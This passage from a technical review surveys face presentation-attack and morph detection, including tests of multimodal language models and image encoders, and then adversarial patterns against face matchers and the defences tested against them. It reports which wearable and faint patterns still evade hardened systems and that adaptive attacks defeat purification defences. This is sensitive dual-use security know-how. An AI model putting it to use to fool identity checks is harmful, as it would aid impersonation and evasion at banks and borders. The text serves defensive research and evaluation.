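The broadest study of pretrained models is the one that Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland published in August 2026. It covers 16 multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, and 30 image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers. The researchers used them in five ways, each with more access to the model than a user of a chatbot would have, apart from the first:

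1. They asked the language model to score a picture from 0 for an attack to 1 for a real person, without any training.
2. They read the model's internal scores for 40 variants of "yes" and "no" as its next word, and trained a small classifier on them.
3. They fine-tuned a language model on questions and answers about attacks, mixed with general questions about faces.
4. They left an image encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output.
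5. They fine-tuned the image encoder together with a classifier.

The table gives the best result for each, with the best older detector for comparison. "All" includes tests on the same dataset that supplied the training data or threshold, and "Other" excludes them.

| Method | PAD, all | PAD, other | Morphs, all | Morphs, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 32.9% | 33.4% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
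| Scores for "yes" and "no" | 31.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Unchanged image encoder | 24.4% | 32.0% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 16.3% | 17.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuned image encoder | 14.9% | 19.8% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| Best older detector | 17.3% | 22.9% | 11.3% | 12.9% |

Prompting alone is far too unreliable for presentation attack detection. Even with a threshold set separately for each dataset, the best model had an average error of 31.1 per cent, and several were at or near 50 per cent. InternVL3's error was 9.2 per cent on CASIA-FASD but 47.3 per cent on Replay-Attack, so a developer who tested it only on CASIA-FASD would have overestimated its accuracy.

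Fine-tuning cut InternVL3's average error from 31.3 to 13.6 per cent. The training data were 55,534 questions and answers about OULU-NPU pictures, such as whether an image showed a printed photograph or a replay. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues call the fine-tuned model PADLLM. Its error rose to 17.2 per cent when they used a threshold set on another dataset.

The table compares PADLLM and the fine-tuned encoder unequally on unfamiliar data, where PADLLM looks better. PADLLM was always trained on OULU-NPU, and "other" means only that its threshold came from another dataset, so some of those tests used pictures from OULU-NPU. Its error was 3.2 per cent on OULU-NPU, 8.3 on CASIA-FASD, 16.2 on MSU-MFSD and 26.6 on Replay-Attack.

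The encoders' results also varied greatly. The best encoder overall had an average error of 3.5 per cent across the four datasets after training on Replay-Attack, but 21.4 per cent after training on OULU-NPU. Testing the encoders before fine-tuning would not have identified it. InternViT-6B, the best encoder before fine-tuning, came 26th of 30 afterwards, and its error rose from 24.4 to 30.0 per cent. Only five of the 30 fine-tuned encoders beat the best older PAD method.

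Morph detection improved more, with sixteen fine-tuned encoders beating the best older detector. The best encoder, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP, had an error of 3.7 per cent. Its error again depended on the source of the training data. It averaged 1.1 per cent after training on morphs made from FFHQ, a collection of varied online photographs, and 6.3 per cent after training on morphs from the more uniform FRGC collection. The fine-tuned language model averaged 2.9 per cent after training on the FFHQ morphs, so the encoder did better when both trained on morphs from the same source.

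The image encoder alone was also much faster. For InternVL3, it took about 2 milliseconds per picture, while the full language model took about 515. The language model can explain its decision in words, which might help an official at a passport office, but the researchers did not check whether the explanations were true.

The morph test was probably easier than the real task. The collections contain morphs made with much the same software, and the study included no printed and scanned pictures, on which Paulo and colleagues saw digital detectors fail. The PAD results come from the four old datasets, which contain mostly prints and replays, and no detector was tested on an unseen attack instrument. The researchers also analysed only single frames, and some of the public test pictures may have been in the models' original training data.

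### Training on simulated attacks

Simulation can supply attacks that a developer has not collected. The simplest method adds the traces of an attack to a photograph of a live face. A program can distort the colours as a printer would, or overlay a screen's moiré bands, and then label the result as fake. To simulate a face swap, it can paste a slightly altered copy of a face back onto the original, which leaves a faint boundary.

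Feng and colleagues used a set of eight such changes, called FAS-Aug. Some imitate the effects of printing and screens. Others imitate the effects of a shaky hand or a poor camera without changing the image's label, so the network learns that a blurred face may still be live.

FAS-Aug's developers trained a detector on only two real datasets, with simulated attacks added. Its error rates were 16.89 per cent on CASIA-FASD and 15.10 per cent on OULU-NPU. GACD, which used no simulated attacks, had error rates of 16.91 and 17.88 per cent, so the simulation helped modestly at most. Feng and colleagues combined FAS-Aug with two other training techniques and raised their average AUC on the standard test from 0.963 to 0.977. Results improved on three datasets but fell slightly on MSU-MFSD. They did not test FAS-Aug separately, so the gain may come more from the other techniques.

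A generator can also create the whole spoof image. DiffFAS uses a diffusion model to turn pictures of live faces into matching spoofs. With two real datasets, its error rates were 15.06 and 16.19 per cent, about the same as FAS-Aug's, and with three its average was 6.86 per cent.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained DINOFAS only on SynthASpoof, a synthetic dataset. Its average error on the four real datasets was 21.41 per cent, more than twice the 9.09 per cent after training on three real ones. Its error on individual datasets ranged from 9.12 per cent on Replay-Attack to 31.30 per cent on CASIA-FASD. Other detectors trained on SynthASpoof also varied widely between datasets. The larger version of FoundPAD had an error of 9.89 per cent on CASIA-FASD but 45.71 per cent on MSU-MFSD.

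Synthetic data may still be a reasonable substitute when real data are scarce. In the Idiap study, the best fine-tuned encoder trained on one real dataset had an error of 19.8 per cent on other datasets, not much better than the 21.41 per cent after training on synthetic data. The thresholds and models differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the limited variety of a single dataset is as serious a problem as the use of synthetic data.

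Training on simulated attacks has worked better against morphs. SelfMAD, the best older morph detector in the Idiap study, learned from simulated blending flaws instead of actual morphs, so it couldn't come to depend on the quirks of a particular morphing program. Its error was 6.5 per cent on familiar collections and 12.9 per cent on others. The error of OrthoMAD, which learned from actual morphs, rose from 9.3 to 34.8 per cent. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues attribute SelfMAD's smaller increase in error to the simulated flaws, which are common to many morphing methods.

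### One detector for physical and digital attacks

A remote identity service may encounter a printed photograph in one session and an injected face swap in the next. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) reports that models trained only on presentation attacks often fail on digital forgeries, and vice versa. One detector can be trained on both, but the two tasks can interfere with each other.

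A print or replay changes the whole picture, whereas a face swap may leave the background and lighting untouched and show flaws only where the software altered the face. Suppose that the prints in a training set look blurrier than live faces, while the face swaps look sharper. Training on the prints raises the weight the detector gives to sharpness as evidence of a live face by 0.4, and training on the swaps lowers it by 0.3. The weight ends up only 0.1 higher, so the detector has learned little about prints and something slightly wrong about swaps.

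Developers have tried several remedies. The paired-sampling method trains on matched pairs of genuine and fake faces, which should make irrelevant differences less useful to the network. *MS-MFAD* (2026) describes a method that simulates traces of both kinds of attack so that the network learns what they have in common. It also describes methods that send different pictures through different parts of the network. *UniShield* (2026) trains a multimodal model to reason from knowledge about attacks, because a model that learns only to give the right label may rely on superficial clues.

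Guo, Wang and colleagues partly separate the detection of physical and digital attacks in *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (December 2025). Their method starts from CLIP and learns prompts, which are strings of numbers that take the place of words in a written description. One branch of prompts serves physical attacks and another serves digital ones, so training on face swaps should not undo what the model has learned about prints. The method also finds difficult examples for further training.

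They tested it on part of UniAttackDataPlus, a dataset with 14 physical and 40 digital types of attack:

| Method | Average error | Equal error rate | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.87% | 34.37% | 0.582 | 59.90% |
| CoOp | 71.29% | 71.29% | 0.220 | 27.18% |
| CoCoOp | 69.67% | 69.67% | 0.203 | 29.87% |
| CFPL-FAS | 29.60% | 29.60% | 0.735 | 71.46% |
| Guo and colleagues | 28.09% | 34.00% | 0.726 | 67.97% |

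The new method has the lowest average error, but the older CFPL-FAS is better on the other three measures. CoOp and CoCoOp are wrong so consistently that reversing their answers would raise their AUCs to about 0.78 and 0.80, higher than any other method's. This may mean swapped labels or a scoring mistake, which would make the comparison with these two methods meaningless.

The benchmark is deliberately difficult, but an average error of 28 per cent is far too high for a bank. Guo and colleagues also did not compare their single detector with two specialised detectors used together, so their results do not show whether a service gains anything by combining the tasks.

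## Can a matcher be made to resist computed patterns?

Developers can retrain the network so that small, well-chosen changes to an image move its embedding less, or they can try to detect or remove a computed pattern before matching. These defences help against some patterns, but they often reduce accuracy on ordinary faces, and many are much less effective once the attacker knows about them.

### Training on attacked images

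In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images with the correct names attached. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, give the objective for face recognition as

$$\min_{\omega,W}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{|\eta_i|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(f_\omega(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i,\,W\big)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a training picture of person *y<sub>i</sub>*, and η<sub>i</sub> is a change of at most ε levels to each number in it. The network *f* has adjustable parameters ω, *W* holds a direction for each person in the training set, and *L* is the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change that does most harm, and the developer solves the outer minimum by finding a network that still gives the right answer. In practice, the program attacks each batch of pictures in several small steps, adjusts the network to recognise the attacked versions, and repeats.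 With nine attack steps, as in these experiments, each picture takes roughly ten times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest change that concealed a person from each network. The median was 1.7 levels out of 255 for an ordinary ArcFace network and 10.3 for a network trained against changes of up to 8 levels. But the second network was only 91.3 per cent accurate on unaltered faces, compared with 98.2 to 99.7 per cent for the 15 ordinary networks. A bank would hardly accept an error rate of nearly 9 per cent to stop an attack that few customers will ever attempt.

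This training also fails to carry over to wearable patterns. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested a network that chose among ten people. Faint changes of up to 8 levels reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 98.9 per cent to zero, while one adversarially trained version recognised 73.6 per cent of the attacked faces. But against strong attacks with simulated eyeglass frames, even the best version recognised fewer than 40 per cent, and it recognised fewer than 70 per cent of ordinary faces. The networks had been trained on faint changes across the whole picture, whereas the frames make large changes to a small part of it.

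### Training on occluding patches

Wu and colleagues therefore trained on large changes in a small area. Their program slides a grey rectangle, covering about 10 per cent of the picture, across the face to find where it most disrupts recognition. It then computes a pattern inside the rectangle and trains the network on the result. This method, called DOA (defence against occlusion attacks), made the network far more resistant to patches covering up to 20 per cent of the picture and to the eyeglass frames, even though the frames have a different shape from the rectangle.

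*FACESEC*, published in 2021, tested DOA more widely. Its framework varies four things about an attack: the kind of pattern, what the attacker knows, whether the aim is concealment or impersonation, and whether each picture gets its own pattern or many share one. The researchers applied it to VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace. They simulated eyeglass frames, stickers on the forehead and cheeks, and printed face masks. The mask patterns were coarse grids of colour, because fabric cannot carry fine detail.

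After DOA training, the masks still concealed people in more than 70 per cent of attempts on four of the five systems. The retrained VGGFace, the kind of network on which Wu and colleagues had developed DOA, withstood more than 70 per cent of attacks with frames and stickers but was very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, training reduced the masks' success from 100 to 24 per cent but protected considerably less against frames and stickers. So a developer can't assume that a defence tested on one network and one accessory will work on others.

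Masks were also the most effective accessory when one pattern had to work for 20 faces. On the undefended systems, they concealed 56 to 91 per cent of people, compared with 2 to 62 per cent for frames. Some of that success may come from covering half the face, whatever the mask's colours. All these attacks were digital simulations, and each system had to choose among only 100 people.

### A newer defence that keeps ordinary accuracy

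Shapira and colleagues retrained existing matchers on the altered faces from their StyleGAN3 search. Their method, StyleAT, trains on unaltered photographs, faces altered by a quick three-step version of the search, and the same altered faces with faint pixel changes added. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that one matcher, RepVGG, still accepted when the attacker knew the matcher and its defence completely. The test used 216 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and a threshold set for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 per cent.

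| Training | Ordinary faces | StyleGAN3 search, permitted change of 2 | DiffPrivate, moderate | DiffPrivate, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 69.4% | 72.7% | 38.0% |
| DOA | 99.5% | 72.7% | 89.4% | 43.1% |
| StyleAT | 99.5% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 50.0% |

StyleAT's training did not include DiffPrivate, the diffusion-based attack that partly relies on hidden patterns, so the improvement is evidence of some general resistance. It came with no loss of accuracy on ordinary faces. On the second collection, VGG-Face, StyleAT's gain against the strongest DiffPrivate attack was much smaller, from 17.4 to 20.6 per cent, and DOA did slightly better at 21.3 per cent.

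People also found faces altered by the strongest DiffPrivate attack much harder to recognise, so some of the matchers' rejections may be correct, as with the largest changes in the StyleGAN3 search. A more serious limitation is that Shapira and colleagues tested only concealment. A matcher that tolerates more changes to a face might also become easier to fool by impersonation, which they did not measure. Retraining each matcher took about four days on eight graphics processors.

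### Does keeping the model secret protect it?

*FACESEC* measured how much less effective attacks are when attackers don't know the target network's architecture or training data and have to use substitutes. The table shows how often attacks hid people from its FaceNet system before any defensive training.

| Pattern | Attacker knows neither | Knows the training data | Knows the architecture | Knows both |
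|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, over the whole picture | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| Stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| Face mask | 30% | 42% | 83% | 100% |

Keeping the architecture secret stopped nearly all the stickers and most of the frames, while keeping the training data secret made little difference. But faint patterns succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts even when the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data.

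Secrecy also gave less protection to systems that compare a face with an enrolled photograph, as a border gate does. In that test, frames computed without any knowledge of the target concealed people from FaceNet in 54 per cent of attempts and from VGGFace in 79 per cent.

An architecture is also hard to keep secret, because many products adapt published designs and an attacker can examine a matcher that runs on a phone. The attacker may not need the exact design, since Yang and colleagues found that patterns transfer well between networks of the same family. An attacker who can query the matcher doesn't need a substitute model at all. The grey forehead patch, for example, was designed using only ArcFace's similarity scores.

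Keeping the network secret therefore makes an attack harder but is a poor main defence. A service gains more by limiting attempts and withholding similarity scores, since these measures still help after an attacker has worked out which network the service uses.

### Detecting attacked images

A detector can examine the picture before the matcher does. The simplest kind is a classifier trained on clean and attacked images. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) explains that such a classifier learns a boundary around known attacks and struggles with new ones. The paper instead proposes learning what clean images look like, much as some presentation attack detection (PAD) methods learn only from live faces. Kilany and Mahfouz say that the usual detectors for attacked faces have worked only in very restricted settings, with a small, fixed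 group of people.

Face recognition has an advantage here because the system often holds a trusted reference photograph. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a detector that finds adversarial accessories by comparing local features of the suspicious face with those of the reference photograph.

An alarm's usefulness depends on the attacker's aim. A bank can refuse a suspected impersonator or ask for other proof of identity. At a watchlist camera, an alarm may reveal that someone is hiding their identity, but not who they are. False alarms are a problem in both settings. Shapira and colleagues point out that ordinary beauty filters also edit faces, so rejecting every edited picture would turn away many honest users.

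### Removing the pattern before matching

Another approach is to clean every picture. Suppose a faint pattern raises five of nine neighbouring pixels by 8 levels and lowers the other four by 8. Replacing all nine with their average reduces the change to 8/9 of a level. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this in small windows at random positions across the face. The averaging also blurs the person's features, so a diffusion model then restores the picture.

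A wearable pattern can survive this treatment, because averaging within a broad stripe of one colour leaves the colour unchanged. *DiffPAD* (2024) warns that cleaning methods designed for faint changes may not work well against patches. Other methods therefore first find the patch, for example by its unusually random texture, and then cover it or fill it in.

*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) compares several methods on LFW faces, using FaceNet and two attacks. GDPA generates a patch, and RHDE chooses where to place an ordinary sticker.

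| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary faces | Under GDPA | Under RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 56.3% | 42.8% |
| JPEG compression | 44.1% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| LGS, which smooths abrupt changes | 60.9% | 71.9% | 53.5% |
| SAC, which finds and removes patches | 100% | 77.3% | 43.2% |
| Jedi, which finds and removes patches | 100% | 74.2% | 43.9% |

SAC and Jedi left ordinary faces recognisable and recovered much of the accuracy lost to GDPA, but they barely helped against RHDE, probably because an ordinary sticker lacks the texture they detect. JPEG compression alone lowered accuracy on ordinary faces about as much as RHDE did without any defence, although Yang and colleagues used it with almost no loss, at 99.6 per cent accuracy. The loss from such a filter evidently depends on its strength and on the task. With LGS, accuracy was higher under GDPA than on ordinary faces, so the columns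 may not be directly comparable.

### Why the tester must know the defence

If an attack is computed without accounting for a filter, it may fail only because the filter disturbs it. An attacker who learns of the filter can include it in the computation, as designers of wearable patterns do with changes in pose and light. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

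DiffPure cleans a picture by adding random noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. When Shapira and colleagues computed DiffPrivate attacks against an undefended matcher, adding DiffPure raised the share of pairs still accepted by up to 36.6 percentage points. But Wang and colleagues found that adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time against a face matcher protected by DiffPure. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) explains that such attackers calculate the gradient back through every denoising step, working in segments to save memory. Wang and colleagues' own defence is still poor, though it reduced the success rate to 77.4 per cent.

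StyleAT's results also depend on what the attacker knows. Against the strongest DiffPrivate attack, the retrained RepVGG accepted 88.9 per cent of the LFW pairs when the attacker, unaware of the retraining, had used the original matcher, but only 50.0 per cent when the attacker used the retrained one.

Adaptive tests can change which version of a defence looks better. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a study of general images, uses additional "signatures" to guide its detector's training. When attackers targeted each detector's own score, a version trained without the signatures was better than the one trained with them at separating attacked images from clean ones.

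### Guaranteeing the answer

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within a stated limit can change the answer. One way to get such a proof for a patch is to judge separate parts of the picture and take the most common answer.

Divide a face picture 112 pixels wide into seven vertical strips, each 16 pixels wide. A network compares each strip with the same strip of the enrolled photograph and votes "match" or "no match", and the majority decides. A patch 16 pixels wide can touch at most two strips, so it can change at most two votes, whatever its colours. The answer is certain to survive if

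$$n_{\text{winner}}-n_{\text{loser}}>2k$$

where *n* counts the votes on each side and *k* is the largest number of strips that the patch can touch.

| Votes without a patch | Worst result after two votes change | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 match, 1 no match | 4 match, 3 no match | Yes |
| 5 match, 2 no match | 3 match, 4 no match | No |
| 1 match, 6 no match | 3 match, 4 no match | Yes |

The first row protects a genuine user from concealment, and the last protects the account from an impostor. But a pair of glasses crosses most or all of the strips, so the guarantee fails. Horizontal strips would help, since frames 30 pixels high can touch only three of them, but then only a unanimous vote is safe. The defence also needs a network that can recognise someone from a strip of forehead, which limits its accuracy.

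PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture with a mask instead of relying on such narrow strips. It tries enough mask positions that at least one hides any patch of the permitted size. If the results differ, it uses a second round of masks to decide between them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that, on a collection of everyday objects, PatchCleanser was right on 83.9 per cent of ordinary pictures. For 62.1 per cent, it could guarantee the right answer against any square patch covering 2 per cent of the image.

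The mask can also hide the detail that determines the answer. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of traffic signs with normally trained networks, because one mask could cover the symbol in the middle. Training one of the networks on masked signs raised its figure from 4.8 to 60.0 per cent. Faces may pose a similar problem, since a mask large enough to cover patterned glasses would also cover the eyes. The glasses in the attacks above occupy about 6.5 per cent of the picture, more than three times the 2 per cent covered by the guarantee.

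A matcher produces an embedding instead of choosing from a list of names, so it needs a different kind of proof. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) provides one for embeddings smoothed with random noise, but it covers only small changes to the whole picture. In Wu and colleagues' results, a related smoothing method kept 83 per cent accuracy under faint changes that reduced an undefended network to 3 per cent, but its accuracy fell below 20 per cent against even fairly weak eyeglass patterns. A guarantee about small changes also doesn't cover the entirely new faces that Kim and colleagues generated.

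### Does PAD stop wearable patterns?

PAD may stop some wearable patterns, but there is little reason to rely on it. Patterned glasses are worn on a living face with real depth, movement and a pulse, so most of the signs that PAD checks are genuine. It could still detect the printed surface if it was trained on similar objects. In the closest of the earlier tests, Ibrahim and colleagues' detector did badly on novelty glasses without a computed pattern when its training data included no such glasses. Some attacks, such as AT3D's printed face shapes, have also got past finished products, and Kilany and Mahfouz report that ProjAttacker's projected light circumvents liveness detection.

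Adding PAD to a hardened matcher is still worthwhile, but multiplying their failure rates can exaggerate the benefit. If PAD missed 20 per cent of patterned glasses and the matcher accepted half of them, independent failures would let 10 per cent through. An attacker can make both fail together by computing one pattern to fool them both. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2024) develops such attacks, which outperformed earlier methods, including on matchers trained to resist adversarial patterns. A layered system therefore needs testing against attacks that target all its layers at once.

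Some useful defences don't depend on either network. Faint patterns usually have to enter as an image file, so protection against injection attacks can block them before they reach the matcher. Staff at a border gate can simply ask travellers to take off patterned glasses and masks.
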